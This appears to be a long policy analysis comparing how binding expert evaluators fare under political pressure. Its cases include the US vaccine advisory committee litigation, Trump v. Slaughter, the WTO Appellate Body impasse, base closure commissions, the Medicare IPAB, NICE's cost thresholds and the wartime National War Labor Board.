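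In June 2025 Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of the committee, citing their financial ties to drug companies, according to The Defender's *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers*. The Defender belongs to Children's Health Defense, a group that campaigns against federal vaccine policy. JCVI faced similar suspicions in Britain, and an official who believes a panel has such ties has a legitimate reason to investigate. But dismissing everyone is a blunt response, because the ties vary from member to member. More usual remedies exist, such as barring a member from votes on a sponsor's product.

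Kennedy's new committee voted to recommend Enflonsia, an antibody treatment that protects infants against the respiratory virus RSV. It later weakened the recommendations for COVID-19 vaccines and, in December 2025, for hepatitis B vaccination of newborns. Kennedy also bypassed the committee. In May 2025, before the dismissals, he issued his own directive on COVID-19 vaccines. On 5 January 2026, the CDC cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommends for children by about a third without a vote by the members he had chosen.

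Defenders of the dismissals point to precedent. Malone and Malone note in *ACIP Goes Back to Court* that the Biden administration removed the members of two scientific committees at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 2021, and that a federal court rejected the removed advisers' claims. The Trump administration replaced members of the EPA's committees again in 2025. Robert Malone is not a neutral source, since Kennedy had appointed him to ACIP, but the comparison is useful because the EPA's committees are purely advisory and their findings do not decide what insurers must cover. Governments evidently replace such panels too, which weakens the claim that evaluators lose their independence because their findings bind.

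Legal force did make the consequences larger. When laws on insurance, pharmacies and public programmes all refer to one committee, whoever controls it can affect all three, and none has another source of new recommendations if the committee stops working.

### The challenge in court

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026 a federal judge in Boston, Brian Murphy, issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before a full trial. He suspended the appointments of 13 members, every vote the new committee had taken, and the January cuts to the childhood schedule. According to the plaintiffs' own account, the American Academy of Pediatrics' *Federal Judge Blocks Immunization Schedule Changes, Stays ACIP Member Appointments* (2026), he also overturned the May 2025 directive.

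According to Your Local Epidemiologist, the judge reasoned that officials could not change the vaccine schedule without the CDC's vaccine advisory committee, because several statutes require the agency to involve it. He also found that only about six of the committee's 15 members had meaningful expertise in vaccines, although the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires a fairly balanced membership. His other reasons were that Kennedy had replaced the whole committee in roughly two days, without the usual search and vetting, and that the government had not adequately explained why it abandoned its established process.

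The Task Force has more legal power than ACIP but less legal protection against unbalanced appointments. Congress exempted it from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, and the Supreme Court took the exemption as confirmation that it is no longer an advisory body. Doctors who object to Kennedy's choices for the Task Force therefore cannot use the argument about balance that succeeded, at least for now, against his choices for ACIP.

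The government appealed only the suspension of the 13 members, not the suspension of their votes or of the January schedule, according to Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026). At the hearing on 6 October 2026, its lawyer said the order kept the committee from meeting because new appointments might also end up in court. The medical groups' lawyer called the suspension an important protection for public health.

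The three appeal judges doubted whether the order had a proper legal basis. According to Malone and Malone, in *The ACIP Case Gets Stranger*, Chief Judge David Barron said that the statute that seemed to authorise the order lets a court postpone an official action, but these appointments had already been made. Judge William Kayatta asked whether the pediatricians would still be injured if the suspended members met and adopted exactly the recommendations the group wanted. Their lawyer said yes, because the committee would still be unbalanced.

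Kayatta's question matters beyond this case because an improperly chosen panel can lose credibility even when it reaches the right answer. Judging a panel only by the outcome of its votes would miss that harm. Whether a medical association can sue over the lost credibility is a separate question, and the judges had good reason to press it.

The appeal had not been decided by mid-November. On 30 October HHS invited nominations for the committee, due by 31 December (Demasi, *Kennedy moves to rebuild ACIP*). The committee last met in December 2025. According to Jaxen in *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline*, three meetings have been cancelled since then and the next is scheduled for 24–26 February 2027.

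The two sides blame each other for the long gap. The administration says the injunction makes new appointments pointless. UA.News' *US vaccine recommendations stalled after ACIP changes blocked*, citing the Guardian, reports experts' reply that Kennedy could have appointed qualified members through the normal procedure at any time. In June the medical groups also accused HHS of stalling its own appeal for months, according to Law360's *Med Groups Slam HHS 'Red Herring' Bid To Fast-Track Appeal*. The court protected the vaccine schedule from a panel it considered unqualified, but it could not appoint a qualified one.

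### Where trust went

Insurers gave an early sign that they no longer relied on the new committee. Their trade association, AHIP, promised to cover through the end of 2026 every vaccine that the committee had recommended as of 1 September 2025, a date before the major changes to the schedule. Newsmax's *Vaccines in Limbo After Court Halts Advisory Panel* (2026) also quotes an industry source who said health plans would keep consulting guidelines from medical societies, including those of pediatricians and infectious disease specialists. AHIP has since extended its promise to the end of 2027, according to Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen*.

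In a sense, the insurers still trusted ACIP as it had been before the changes, and its earlier recommendations kept their credibility after the people who made them had gone. But the pledge is not pure evidence of trust, because insurers may also have had commercial motives. Withdrawing familiar vaccines would anger customers and could leave plans paying to treat the diseases.

With the federal process stalled, physician groups wrote their own guidance on autumn vaccines for older adults. By December 2025, eight states required the insurers they regulate to cover vaccines beyond the federal minimum. In February 2026, fourteen state attorneys general sued over the federal changes, and New York later joined their case, according to The Defender's *Lawyers for RFK Jr. Ask Court to Allow CDC Vaccine Advisers*.

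None of these substitutes has the legal reach of an ACIP recommendation. State coverage laws do not apply to employers that insure their own workers, and those employers' plans cover about two-thirds of Americans with job-based insurance. Medical societies' guidelines are not legally binding. When Moderna's new mRNA flu vaccine won approval in August 2026 for adults aged 50 and over, private insurers did not have to cover it, because the committee had not recommended it. Ron Kroening, a 63-year-old with asthma whose doctor had advised the vaccine, paid $40 for it. The committee is not due to meet again until February 2027, so insurers with calendar-year plans will not have to cover the vaccine before January 2029. Medicare, the federal programme for people over 65, covers it now because Congress wrote flu vaccines directly into the law.

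The behaviour of insurers, doctors and states is better evidence of professional opinion than of public opinion. Dorit Reiss, a vaccine expert cited by UA.News, thinks confidence in the committee's independence has suffered so badly that the committee may never work as it once did. But some Americans distrusted the old committee and welcomed its removal. Retsef Levi, one of Kennedy's appointees, called the injunction "highly politicized" and asked how a judge could assess experts' qualifications. Trust has moved to other bodies, but their independence is also open to challenge. Opponents of the American Academy of Pediatrics point out that it takes money from Pfizer, Moderna, Merck and Sanofi, a charge similar to the one Kennedy made against the members he dismissed.

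### Removal for cause after *Trump v. Slaughter*

The Supreme Court has now made it much harder for Congress to limit the removal of federal evaluators to cases of misconduct or neglect, which would be an obvious way to protect them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, has five members with seven-year terms. By statute, the President could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two of them, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, saying their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and they sued.

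In 1935, the Court upheld the same protection for FTC commissioners in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, reasoning that the commission's work resembled that of a court or a legislature. On 29 June 2026, it overruled that decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) explains that the Court kept only the observation that an agency exercising no executive power may fall outside the rule. The FTC makes rules, decides cases in-house and sues on behalf of the government, and the majority counted all of this as executive power, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. The decision affects more than two dozen agencies run by boards or commissions, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling*.

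Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the dissenters, argued that the Constitution's text, its history and long practice all allow Congress to limit the reasons for which a President may dismiss such officials. Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Gives Trump 'King-Like' Power to Purge Independent Agencies* (2026) quotes her view that the majority had given the President a power that even the English Crown lacked.

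Together, *Braidwood* and *Slaughter* give the argument against binding power a new legal basis. Members of a panel that only advises are not officers. Once their findings bind, they exercise significant federal authority, and if that authority is executive, Congress probably cannot protect them from removal at will. Under this reading, giving an evaluator's findings legal force tempts the government to interfere and also rules out the evaluator's strongest defence, which is protection from removal. Congress could still require Senate confirmation for Task Force members, which would make it harder to appoint unqualified people, but a President could dismiss them at any time after they were confirmed.

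The rulings do not fully settle the matter, because "significant authority" and "executive power" are different tests. The Court declined to define the limits of executive power because it considered the FTC an easy case, and it left the question of specialised courts outside the main judiciary for later, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes. An evaluator that establishes facts and leaves the consequences to another body could argue that it exercises no executive power. That argument would be harder for the Task Force to make, because its grades determine what insurers must cover.

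The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, remains an exception for now. On the same day as *Slaughter*, the Court ruled five to four that Trump could not remove Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, while her lawsuit continued. Ballotpedia quotes Chief Justice John Roberts's concern that a different result would make for-cause protection little better than at-will employment. HR Dive reports that the majority relied partly on a long tradition of keeping monetary policy free of executive influence. Few existing evaluators could claim such a tradition, and no new one could. State governments have more room to protect evaluators from removal, because both rulings concern federal officers.

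Congress may also be able to model an evaluator on the patent office's judges, who decide disputes over the validity of patents and whom the government can remove only for cause. In 2021 the Court accepted these judges as inferior officers after ensuring that the head of the office could review their decisions. Such an evaluator would protect its members from dismissal over an unwelcome finding, while a politically accountable official could still reject the finding. It is uncertain whether that protection would survive a challenge today. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes a legal scholar, Metzger, who called the language of *Slaughter* exceptionally broad and noted that the majority made no exception even for the laws that protect ordinary civil servants.

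## Ways of rejecting a binding finding: trade tribunals, base closures and health spending

An override, such as the patent office head's power to reverse its judges, lets the losing side fight a finding without attacking the evaluator. How well this works depends on who may reject a finding and how hard it is for them to do so. A finding that can be rejected easily amounts to advice, while one that is nearly impossible to reject leaves opponents looking for other ways to avoid it. World trade tribunals, American base closure commissions, a Medicare savings board and England's assessor of medicines all had different rules for rejecting findings, and their opponents reacted differently.

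### World trade under the old veto

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) set the main rules of world trade from 1948 until 1995. A government that believed another had broken them could ask for a panel, originally made up of officials from neutral countries, to judge the complaint. GATT members took every decision by consensus, so the accused government could block the creation of the panel, the adoption of its report or the authorisation of sanctions. A report was not binding unless the members adopted it.

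Losing governments used this veto less than one might expect. In *The New WTO Dispute Settlement Procedure*, Hudec (1999) counted about 115 disputes in the 1980s and judged that GATT was still settling over 80% of its cases successfully at the end of the decade. Losing governments felt pressure to comply with a ruling even after blocking its adoption. Hudec's explanation is that large and small countries alike wanted working rules, and each veto damaged a system that the vetoing government might need for its own complaints.

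Later events support Hudec. By the end of 1990 governments had agreed on a new procedure without a veto, although it did not start until 1995. In the meantime losers blocked 12 of the last 29 GATT rulings, including six of the last nine. A veto could no longer do lasting harm, because the old procedure was already due to be replaced. These figures are provisional and the numbers small, and Hudec, who had sat on panels himself, relied heavily on private conversations with officials. Other trade lawyers judge the old system more harshly, since losers had blocked a growing number of rulings from the early 1980s. Still, the pattern suggests that governments with a legal right to veto can be deterred from using it by the harm it would do.

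Governments gave up their veto over GATT rulings in exchange for limits on US trade sanctions, not because they had become more willing to obey. In December 1988 they considered the veto and kept it, reasoning that it was unproductive to force a ruling on a government that would not accept it. But that year the United States Congress had expanded Section 301, a law under which the US punished trading partners on its own judgement. When other governments protested, the US replied that GATT was too slow and too weak, and pointed to the veto. Within a year, the US agreed to a legal obligation not to impose such sanctions unilaterally, and the others agreed to accept binding rulings. Hudec thought governments had chosen the more distant of two evils. He warned in 1999 that the new rules demanded more obedience than governments were ready to give.

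### From blocking rulings to blocking appointments

The World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced GATT's organisation in 1995 and reversed its voting rule. A panel's report now took effect unless every member government objected, including the one that had won. According to Pelc (2024), in *Institutional innovation in response to backlash*, Canada, the European Union and Japan wanted an appeals stage as a safeguard because no single government could now block a bad report. The United States was less keen and expected appeals only in extraordinary cases, but governments soon appealed most of the cases they lost.

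The appeals went to the Appellate Body, which had seven adjudicators, three of whom heard each case. Adjudicators served four-year terms, renewable once. Member governments chose them by consensus, so a single government could block an appointment, even though it could not block a ruling.

At first the new procedure looked like a success. Governments brought about 30 cases a year in its first three years, up from about 16 a year between 1990 and 1993, though part of the rise came from the new trade agreements covering more subjects. Hudec reports that panel reports from two and a half years of the WTO contained as much legal reasoning as those from the previous ten years of GATT, partly because cases were more complex and partly because rulings now bound governments and could be appealed. This counts against the claim that evaluators with binding power soften or narrow their findings, as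 does the later complaint by the Appellate Body's main critic that it decided too much.

### The American complaints

That critic was the United States. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which negotiates trade agreements for the President, set out its case in *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020). Several of the complaints concern procedure:

- The treaty gives the Appellate Body at most 90 days to decide an appeal. From 2011 it routinely took longer, sometimes more than a year, without consulting the parties.
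- It let adjudicators finish cases after their terms had expired, under a rule it had written itself, although only member governments can appoint adjudicators.
- It reviewed panels' findings of fact, including the meaning of a country's own laws, when its authority covered only questions of law.
- It gave opinions on issues that it did not need to decide, and told other WTO bodies how to do their work.
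- It expected panels to follow its earlier interpretations unless they had "cogent reasons" not to, a phrase that appears in no WTO agreement.

USTR also argued that the Appellate Body had invented obligations. For example, the Appellate Body held that the rules forbid zeroing, a method of calculating anti-dumping duties, while USTR maintains that no text does. Dumping broadly means selling a product abroad for less than at home, and the importing country may charge a duty to offset the difference. Suppose an exporter makes two sales, one $10 below the home price and one $10 above it. On average there is no dumping. Under zeroing, the importing country counts the second difference as zero and finds $10 of dumping.

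USTR's underlying objection was that a rule made by "three individuals sitting in Geneva" without U.S. agreement or congressional approval had no democratic legitimacy.

A government that often loses has an obvious motive to find fault with the tribunal. USTR counted 155 disputes against the United States, more than a quarter of the total, and cited analyses in which about 90% of those that complainants pursued led to a finding against it. This rate does not prove bias, because governments tend to pursue the cases they expect to win. But self-interest does not explain every US objection. Hart and Murrill (2021), in *The World Trade Organization’s (WTO’s) Appellate Body*, note that the US objected to a missed deadline in 2011 after winning a case over Chinese tyres, and to an adjudicator's expired term in 2018 after winning one over subsidies to Airbus. Other governments shared some of its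 concerns. Defenders of the Appellate Body answered that it lacked staff, that governments had written vague rules, and that interpreting a treaty always leaves room for judgement.

The United States could have accepted any single defeat, because a government that loses at the WTO can keep the offending measure if it offers trade benefits as compensation or accepts retaliation. Neither option frees it from an interpretation that panels will apply to it in later cases. Member governments can adopt their own interpretation to displace the Appellate Body's, but in practice they decide by consensus, and whoever benefits from a ruling has no reason to agree. *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) described this inability to correct an interpretation long before the crisis. According to the Bertelsmann Stiftung (2020), a German foundation, Chile and the United States had already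 proposed giving governments more control over rulings, and other members had rejected the idea. That left appointments as the one decision a dissatisfied government could still block alone.

### The empty tribunal

US pressure on Appellate Body appointments built up slowly. In 2011 the Obama administration declined to support a second term for Jennifer Hillman, whom the United States had nominated. It opposed a Kenyan nominee in 2014 and in 2016 blocked the reappointment of Seung Wha Chang of South Korea, citing "abstract discussions" in his opinions. Governments later filled those seats. The Trump administration then blocked every appointment as terms expired, and on 11 December 2019 the Appellate Body no longer had the three adjudicators it needed to hear a case. The Biden administration continued to block appointments.

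Governments cannot adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending, and an appeal stays pending indefinitely when nobody can hear it. Trade lawyers call this appealing into the void. It restores the losing government's veto, which the 1995 reform was supposed to abolish. Pelc reported 18 such appeals, eight of them by the United States. By September 2026 the total had reached 25, the WTO's legal director said in an interview for the Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). Kanth (2026) reported in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* that in February 2026 the United States appealed against a ruling on its clean-energy tax credits on the same day that it again blocked the appointment of anyone to hear the appeal.

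Many governments nonetheless avoid appealing into the void, and only four such appeals were made in the past year. In March 2026 the WTO's Director-General counted 22 new disputes in two years, five panel reports that governments had adopted without an appeal, and eight other disputes the parties had resolved themselves, according to EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. The system again resembles GATT, in which a ruling's effect depended largely on the loser's willingness to accept it.

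In 2020 the European Union and 15 other WTO members turned that willingness into a commitment by setting up the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). They promised to take appeals against one another to arbitration under a little-used clause of the WTO's rules, which makes the result binding without a vote of the full membership. They also answered some of the American complaints by setting time limits for decisions, word limits for submissions and awards, and explicit limits on what arbitrators may decide. By March 2026 the arrangement covered 61 WTO members, counting each EU country, but had resolved only two appeals. The list of members in the WTO's *Supporting the Rules-Based Multilateral Trading System* (2026) includes China, Japan and the United Kingdom, but neither the United States nor India.

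Pelc tested whether the arrangement changed its members' behaviour before any ruling. He found that, compared with governments outside it, members became less likely to impose harmful trade measures on one another and more likely to open their markets, and that the difference grew over time. The countries that joined tended to have the most to gain from challenging their partners' measures. Since they chose to join, some may have been planning friendlier trade relations anyway. By the same analysis, the United States has comparatively little to gain from stronger enforcement, which may help explain why it is in no hurry to restore it.

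By late 2026 governments had still not agreed to restore the Appellate Body. A ministerial meeting in Cameroon in March ended without an agreement. USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) blamed the deadlock on Brazil and Turkey, which had blocked a separate deal on digital trade, and said the deadlock had also held up an American reform plan. On 24 November Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the body's seats. The United States refused, having listed 56 examples of overreach between 2000 and 2019, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). Governments are also discussing whether to make panel reports final. That would end appeals to a body that cannot hear them, but it would also remove the right of appeal, the safeguard that Canada,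 the EU and Japan asked for when the veto ended.

### Base closures and the all-or-nothing list

Ordinary voting is a poor way to decide which American military bases to close. Closing an unneeded base saves every taxpayer a little money but eliminates thousands of jobs in one district, so that district's representatives fight hard to keep it and hardly anyone opposes them. In 1977 Congress required the Defense Department to carry out long studies before any major closure, and opponents could challenge those studies in court. The department soon found it almost impossible to close a base on its own authority.

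Congress broke the deadlock in 1988 by having a bipartisan commission draw up a list of bases to close, which Congress would accept or reject as a whole. The Secretary of Defense appointed that commission, and critics complained that its choice of bases was partisan, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Base Closures*. A 1990 law therefore had the President nominate the commissioners, subject to Senate confirmation. Commissions worked under that law in 1991, 1993 and 1995, and under a revised version in 2005.

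The Secretary of Defense draws up a list of closures based on a plan for the country's future forces and published criteria. The commission holds hearings, visits bases and may drop, change or add entries. The President approves or rejects the entire list, and may send it back once for revision. If he approves it, the closures go ahead unless Congress passes a resolution against the entire list within 45 days. Since the President can veto that resolution, Congress in practice needs a two-thirds majority in both houses to block the closures.

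Congress has never rejected a list of base closures. Under these rules, members cannot remove individual bases from the list, so they cannot trade votes to save each other's bases. Most members have no base on the list, and those who do can vote against it and tell their voters so, knowing that it will pass anyway.

The first four rounds produced recommendations to close or realign 97 major bases, and the department had finished work on all 451 sites, large and small, by the end of fiscal year 2001. It estimated net savings of about $15.5 billion, according to Lockwood (2002) in *Military Base Closures*. The department had an interest in a high figure, but another edition of *Military Base Closures* reports that Congress's auditors reached a higher one, $16.7 billion.

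The commissions did more than approve the department's list. They added 35 bases to it in 1991, 72 in 1993, 36 in 1995 and eight in 2005, according to the Congressional Research Service, though these counts do not show how many of the added bases closed. The 2005 commission also examined 42 Air Force proposals, 37 of which concerned the Air National Guard, the part-time force that state governors command in peacetime. Its members and staff made 182 site visits and held 20 regional hearings, where communities facing the loss of a base could dispute the evidence in public.

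In 2005 Senator Trent Lott of Mississippi, worried about bases in his state, held up the nomination of the base closure commission's chairman. President George W. Bush bypassed him by appointing the commissioners during a Senate recess. Even a successful blockade would have delayed only one round of closures, because each commission dissolved when it finished its work.

A dispute in 1995 showed that a president could approve a closure list and then limit its effect. The Air Force had five large maintenance depots and too little work for them. The department proposed to shrink all five, but the commission voted to close two, at McClellan Air Force Base in California and Kelly Air Force Base in Texas. President Clinton faced re-election the next year, and both states had many electoral votes. He approved the list, then announced that private contractors would take over much of the work at the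 two sites, which would keep many jobs there.

Members of Congress from Georgia, Oklahoma and Utah, home to the other three depots, had expected the work to move to their states. They accused Clinton of accepting the list while rewriting the part he disliked. The administration replied that the commission's own wording allowed work to go to the private sector. Whichever side was right about the law, the all-or-nothing rule worked only while legislators believed that nobody else was getting an exception. The department asked for new rounds in the late 1990s, and Congress refused until 2001. Members with vulnerable bases would have resisted anyway, but the dispute over the depots gave them a respectable reason to do so.

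The commissions' legal authority expired in April 2006, and the Congressional Research Service's *Base Closure and Realignment (BRAC)* (2019) lists no round after 2005. Congress can therefore also reject the process itself simply by not creating another commission, which is easier than overturning a commission's findings.

### A Medicare board without members

The Affordable Care Act of 2010, which gave the Preventive Services Task Force's grades their legal force, also created a board meant to do for health spending what the commissions had done for bases. Medicare was growing expensive, and Congress found it hard to cut payments to hospitals and doctors in every member's district. The Independent Payment Advisory Board, made up of 15 experts, was to propose the savings instead. Although the board was called advisory, its proposals would have been binding.

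Each year Medicare's chief actuary was to forecast how fast spending per patient was growing. If the forecast exceeded a target, the board had to propose savings. The Health Secretary had to carry them out unless Congress passed an alternative within a few months that saved as much. The Senate needed a three-fifths majority to accept smaller savings. The board could not ration care, raise patients' premiums or cut their benefits, so most of the burden would have fallen on those whom Medicare pays.

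The President was to appoint the members to six-year terms with the Senate's consent, and could remove them only for neglect of duty or malfeasance. This was much stronger formal protection than the Task Force has, but after *Trump v. Slaughter* the limit on removal would probably not have survived a legal challenge.

No President ever nominated anyone to the board. Spending growth stayed below the target, so no savings were due and President Obama had no need to start a confirmation fight. Republicans opposed the whole Act, and some called the board a "death panel" even though the law forbade it to ration care. Doctors' groups and drug companies disliked the board for more practical reasons, and some Democrats disliked it because they thought it took over Congress's work. Members also had to serve full-time and could hold no other job, which would have made it hard to recruit leading doctors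 and economists.

Leaving the board's seats empty would not have stopped the cuts, because the Act required the Health Secretary to write a proposal if the board failed to produce one. It would have transferred the board's power to a single politician, which gave critics another reason to demand repeal. The Act was also written to prevent repeal. It provided for a special resolution to abolish the board, which Congress could pass only in 2017 and only with three-fifths majorities. But one Congress cannot stop a later one from passing an ordinary law, and in February 2018 Congress abolished the board as part of a budget deal with votes from both parties.

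The base commissions let legislators shift the blame for a painful decision. The Medicare board offered much the same, but legislators rejected it. One difference is that a list of base closures spares most districts, whereas every district has doctors and hospitals that depend on Medicare. Another is that each base commission reported once, on a task Congress had just set, while the board would have kept proposing savings as long as costs grew too quickly. The board also never produced a finding, so it had no beneficiaries to defend it.

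### NICE and the price of a year of health

The British government modelled its vaccine committee's binding recommendations on those of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). NICE opened in 1999, under a slightly different name, to advise the National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments were worth their cost. It came under pressure before its recommendations became binding. In its first year it advised against Relenza, a flu drug, and the manufacturer, Glaxo Wellcome, warned ministers that such decisions could drive the industry out of Britain.

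At first, some local health bodies funded the drugs NICE recommended and others did not. From January 2002 ministers required all of them to pay for a recommended treatment, normally within three months. The law does not forbid anyone to pay for a drug that NICE rejects, but NHS bodies seldom do.

NICE measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year in full health, and a year in poorer health counts as a fraction of one. Suppose patients on the existing treatment live two years at a quality of 0.5, which makes 1 QALY, and patients on a new drug live three years at 0.6, which makes 1.8. The drug adds 0.8 of a QALY. If it costs £25,600 more per patient, each extra QALY costs £25,600 ÷ 0.8, or £32,000.

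For more than 20 years NICE usually accepted treatments that cost less than £20,000 per QALY and wanted stronger reasons as the figure approached £30,000. At £32,000 per QALY, the drug in the example would normally have failed. If the manufacturer had cut the extra cost to £20,000, each QALY would have cost £25,000, and the drug might have passed with support from other considerations. A provisional rejection often begins a negotiation over price, and many companies then offer the NHS a confidential discount.

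Companies, patient groups and doctors can comment on a draft finding before NICE finalises it. They can then appeal on the grounds that NICE acted unfairly, exceeded its powers or reached a conclusion that the evidence could not reasonably support. The appeal panel does not judge the drug itself, and if an appeal succeeds it normally sends the question back to the committee. Courts have taken a similar approach. In 2008 the Court of Appeal ruled that NICE had treated the drug company Eisai unfairly by refusing to give it a working version of the economic model behind a decision on Alzheimer's drugs. NICE had to disclose the model, but the judges did not decide whether the drugs were worth their price.

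When ministers disliked a NICE rejection, they found other ways to pay for the drug. In 2002, the year funding became compulsory, NICE turned down beta interferon for multiple sclerosis, but the Department of Health arranged with the manufacturers to supply it on the understanding that prices would fall if patients did worse than expected. In the 2010 election campaign, David Cameron's Conservatives promised a broader scheme, the Cancer Drugs Fund. From 2011 it had a budget of £200 million a year for cancer drugs that NICE had rejected or not yet assessed.

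The Cancer Drugs Fund left NICE's findings in place but removed much of their effect. A company selling a cancer drug had less reason to lower its price for NICE if the fund would pay the higher one. Patients with other diseases had no such fund, so the NHS was paying more for the same gain in health when the illness was cancer. Spending soon went far over budget, so in 2016 the government restored most of NICE's lost authority by letting it decide which drugs entered a reformed fund. Drugs mostly entered for a limited period while doctors gathered better evidence.

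Cost can also delay the introduction of a drug that NICE has recommended. A drug can be good value for each patient but hard to afford when many patients need it. Since 2017 the NHS has therefore been able to ask NICE for more time to introduce a treatment with a very large total cost, originally set at £20 million in any of its first three years.

In December 2025, as part of an agreement with the United States on drug prices and tariffs, the British government announced that NICE's threshold range would rise to £25,000–£35,000 per QALY. The drug in the example, at £32,000, would now fall within it. The government also proposed to let ministers direct NICE on the threshold, though NICE would still assess each drug.

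There is a good argument for that division of labour. How much the public should pay for an extra year of health is a political question, and NICE had left its threshold unchanged through two decades of inflation. But economists have estimated that the NHS gains a QALY for well under £20,000 by spending on its ordinary services. If they are right, raising the threshold takes more health from other patients than the newly approved treatments provide. An independent evaluator would have had to answer that objection with evidence, whereas a minister with a power of direction can raise the threshold to settle a trade dispute without doing so.

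### Which override rules preserved authority

| Body | Who could reject a finding | What it took | What opponents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATT panels | The losing government | One objection | Mostly complied until a replacement was on its way |
| WTO Appellate Body | All governments together | Unanimity, including the winner | Blocked appointments, then appealed into the void |
| Base closure commissions | The President or Congress | Rejection of the entire list | Altered how closures worked; refused new rounds |
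| Medicare board | Congress | A new law with equal savings, or a three-fifths Senate vote | Left it empty and repealed it |
| NICE | Nobody, for a single recommendation | A change in the funding rules | Paid for rejected drugs separately; moved the threshold |

The difficulty of rejecting a finding does not by itself explain whether a body kept its authority. Rejection was easy under GATT and hard under the base closure law, yet both systems kept their authority for years. Rejection was also hard at the WTO and for the Medicare board, but opponents disabled the first and abolished the second. The bodies differed in many other ways, including how powerful their opponents were, so no single clause in a statute fully explains what happened to them.

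It seems to matter more whether the available form of rejection addresses what opponents object to. A district that loses a base objects to one decision, and the law gives its representatives a fair hearing and a recorded vote. The United States objected to the interpretations that would decide its future cases. It could accept a penalty instead of complying with a WTO ruling, but it had no workable way to change those interpretations. NICE's critics can contest the evidence through consultation and appeal, and ministers can argue openly about the threshold. But cancer patients and companies that wanted an exception had no way to get one within the system, so their demands led to a separate fund.

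Overrides also work better when they are conspicuous. A President who rejects a list of base closures must do so by a deadline and take responsibility for the whole list. The American Health Secretary is far less exposed when he blocks Task Force ratings. Clinton's handling of the depots damaged trust more than an open rejection might have, because he appeared to respect the commission's finding while avoiding its consequences.

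The rule for empty seats should be drafted as carefully as the rule for rejecting findings. At the WTO, an appeal suspends the panel's report even when nobody can hear it, so a government can gain by blocking appointments. If the treaty had made a panel's report final when an appeal went undecided for 90 days, an empty Appellate Body would have made panel rulings harder to escape. The United States might still have objected to the adjudicators, but it would have gained much less by keeping their seats vacant.

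## Consent of the parties: wage boards and arbitrators

A body that settles pay cannot rely on legal force alone. If it awards too little, workers can strike, work slowly or leave, and no government can prosecute them all. If it awards too much, employers can cut jobs or shut down. Governments have therefore tried to secure both sides' consent in advance by giving them seats on the board or letting them help choose the arbitrator.

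Between 1942 and 1973 the United States had three national wage boards with equal numbers of members from labour, employers and the public. The labour and employer members knew what their own side would tolerate, could bargain privately inside the board, and had to defend the result to the people they represented. The public members, mostly professors and lawyers, had the deciding votes when the other two groups disagreed. But any two groups could outvote the third, whose best remaining option was to resign. Vacant seats stopped the WTO's Appellate Body from hearing cases, but a wage board could still vote without its labour members. The danger was that workers would stop accepting rulings their leaders no longer supported.

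### The National War Labor Board, 1942–1945

The board's predecessor, the National Defense Mediation Board, could only recommend settlements. In November 1941 it declined to recommend compulsory union membership in coal mines owned by steel companies. Its members from the Congress of Industrial Organizations, one of the two main union federations, resigned. The board soon collapsed, so a walkout could evidently destroy even a board whose findings were not binding.

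A month later the country was at war. Union and business leaders, meeting at the President's request, agreed to have no strikes or lockouts during the war and to let a new board settle disputes. *Executive Order 9017* (Roosevelt, 1942) created the National War Labor Board, with four members from each group. According to *Creating the National War Labor Board* (Workman, 2012), the board could step into any dispute it thought threatened the war effort and impose a settlement.

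Unions had given up striking, their main source of leverage, and wanted something in return. The board gave them "maintenance of membership", which required workers who belonged to a union and did not resign within a short period to stay in it until the contract ended. Employers disliked the rule, but it protected unions from losing members while they could not strike, and union membership grew quickly during the war.

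More than 80% of the disputes concerned wages. In July 1942, in a case about several smaller steel companies, the board adopted what became known as the Little Steel formula. Living costs had risen by about 15% since January 1941, so the board limited general wage increases to 15% of a group's hourly earnings in that month. A group that earned 80 cents an hour in January 1941 could go up to 92 cents. A group already raised from 80 to 88 cents could get only four cents more. The board also allowed increases to raise very low pay, correct unequal rates within and between plants, and give women equal pay, according to *National War Labor Board, World War II*.

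The board had adopted the formula to help it decide disputes, but the government soon used it to control inflation. In October 1942 Congress authorised President Roosevelt to stabilise wages, and he barred employers from raising them without the board's approval. The board could now reject a pay rise that an employer and a union both wanted. In April 1943 Roosevelt's "hold-the-line" order turned the formula into a ceiling and took away most of the board's discretion to correct unequal rates. A directive the following month restored some of that discretion. The ceiling stayed the same as living costs kept rising.

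In 1944 a federal appeals court declined to review one of the board's orders in a dispute because it considered the order only advisory. But if a company or union disobeyed, the board could report it to the President, who could seize the business. Soldiers carried the chairman of the retailer Montgomery Ward out of his office that year after the company defied the board over its union contract. The wage controls had more ordinary penalties, including the loss of tax deductions for employers who paid unapproved increases.

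Most parties complied. The board and its regional offices received 20,692 disputes and disposed of 17,650 of them. The most serious defiance came from the coal miners' union, whose leader, John L. Lewis, refused to appear before the board in 1943. The miners struck repeatedly, and the government seized the mines. Lewis eventually won them more money through pay for time spent travelling underground, which left the basic ceiling formally intact. Other workers held short strikes without their unions' approval. The country had nearly 5,000 strikes in 1944, up from about 3,000 in 1942.

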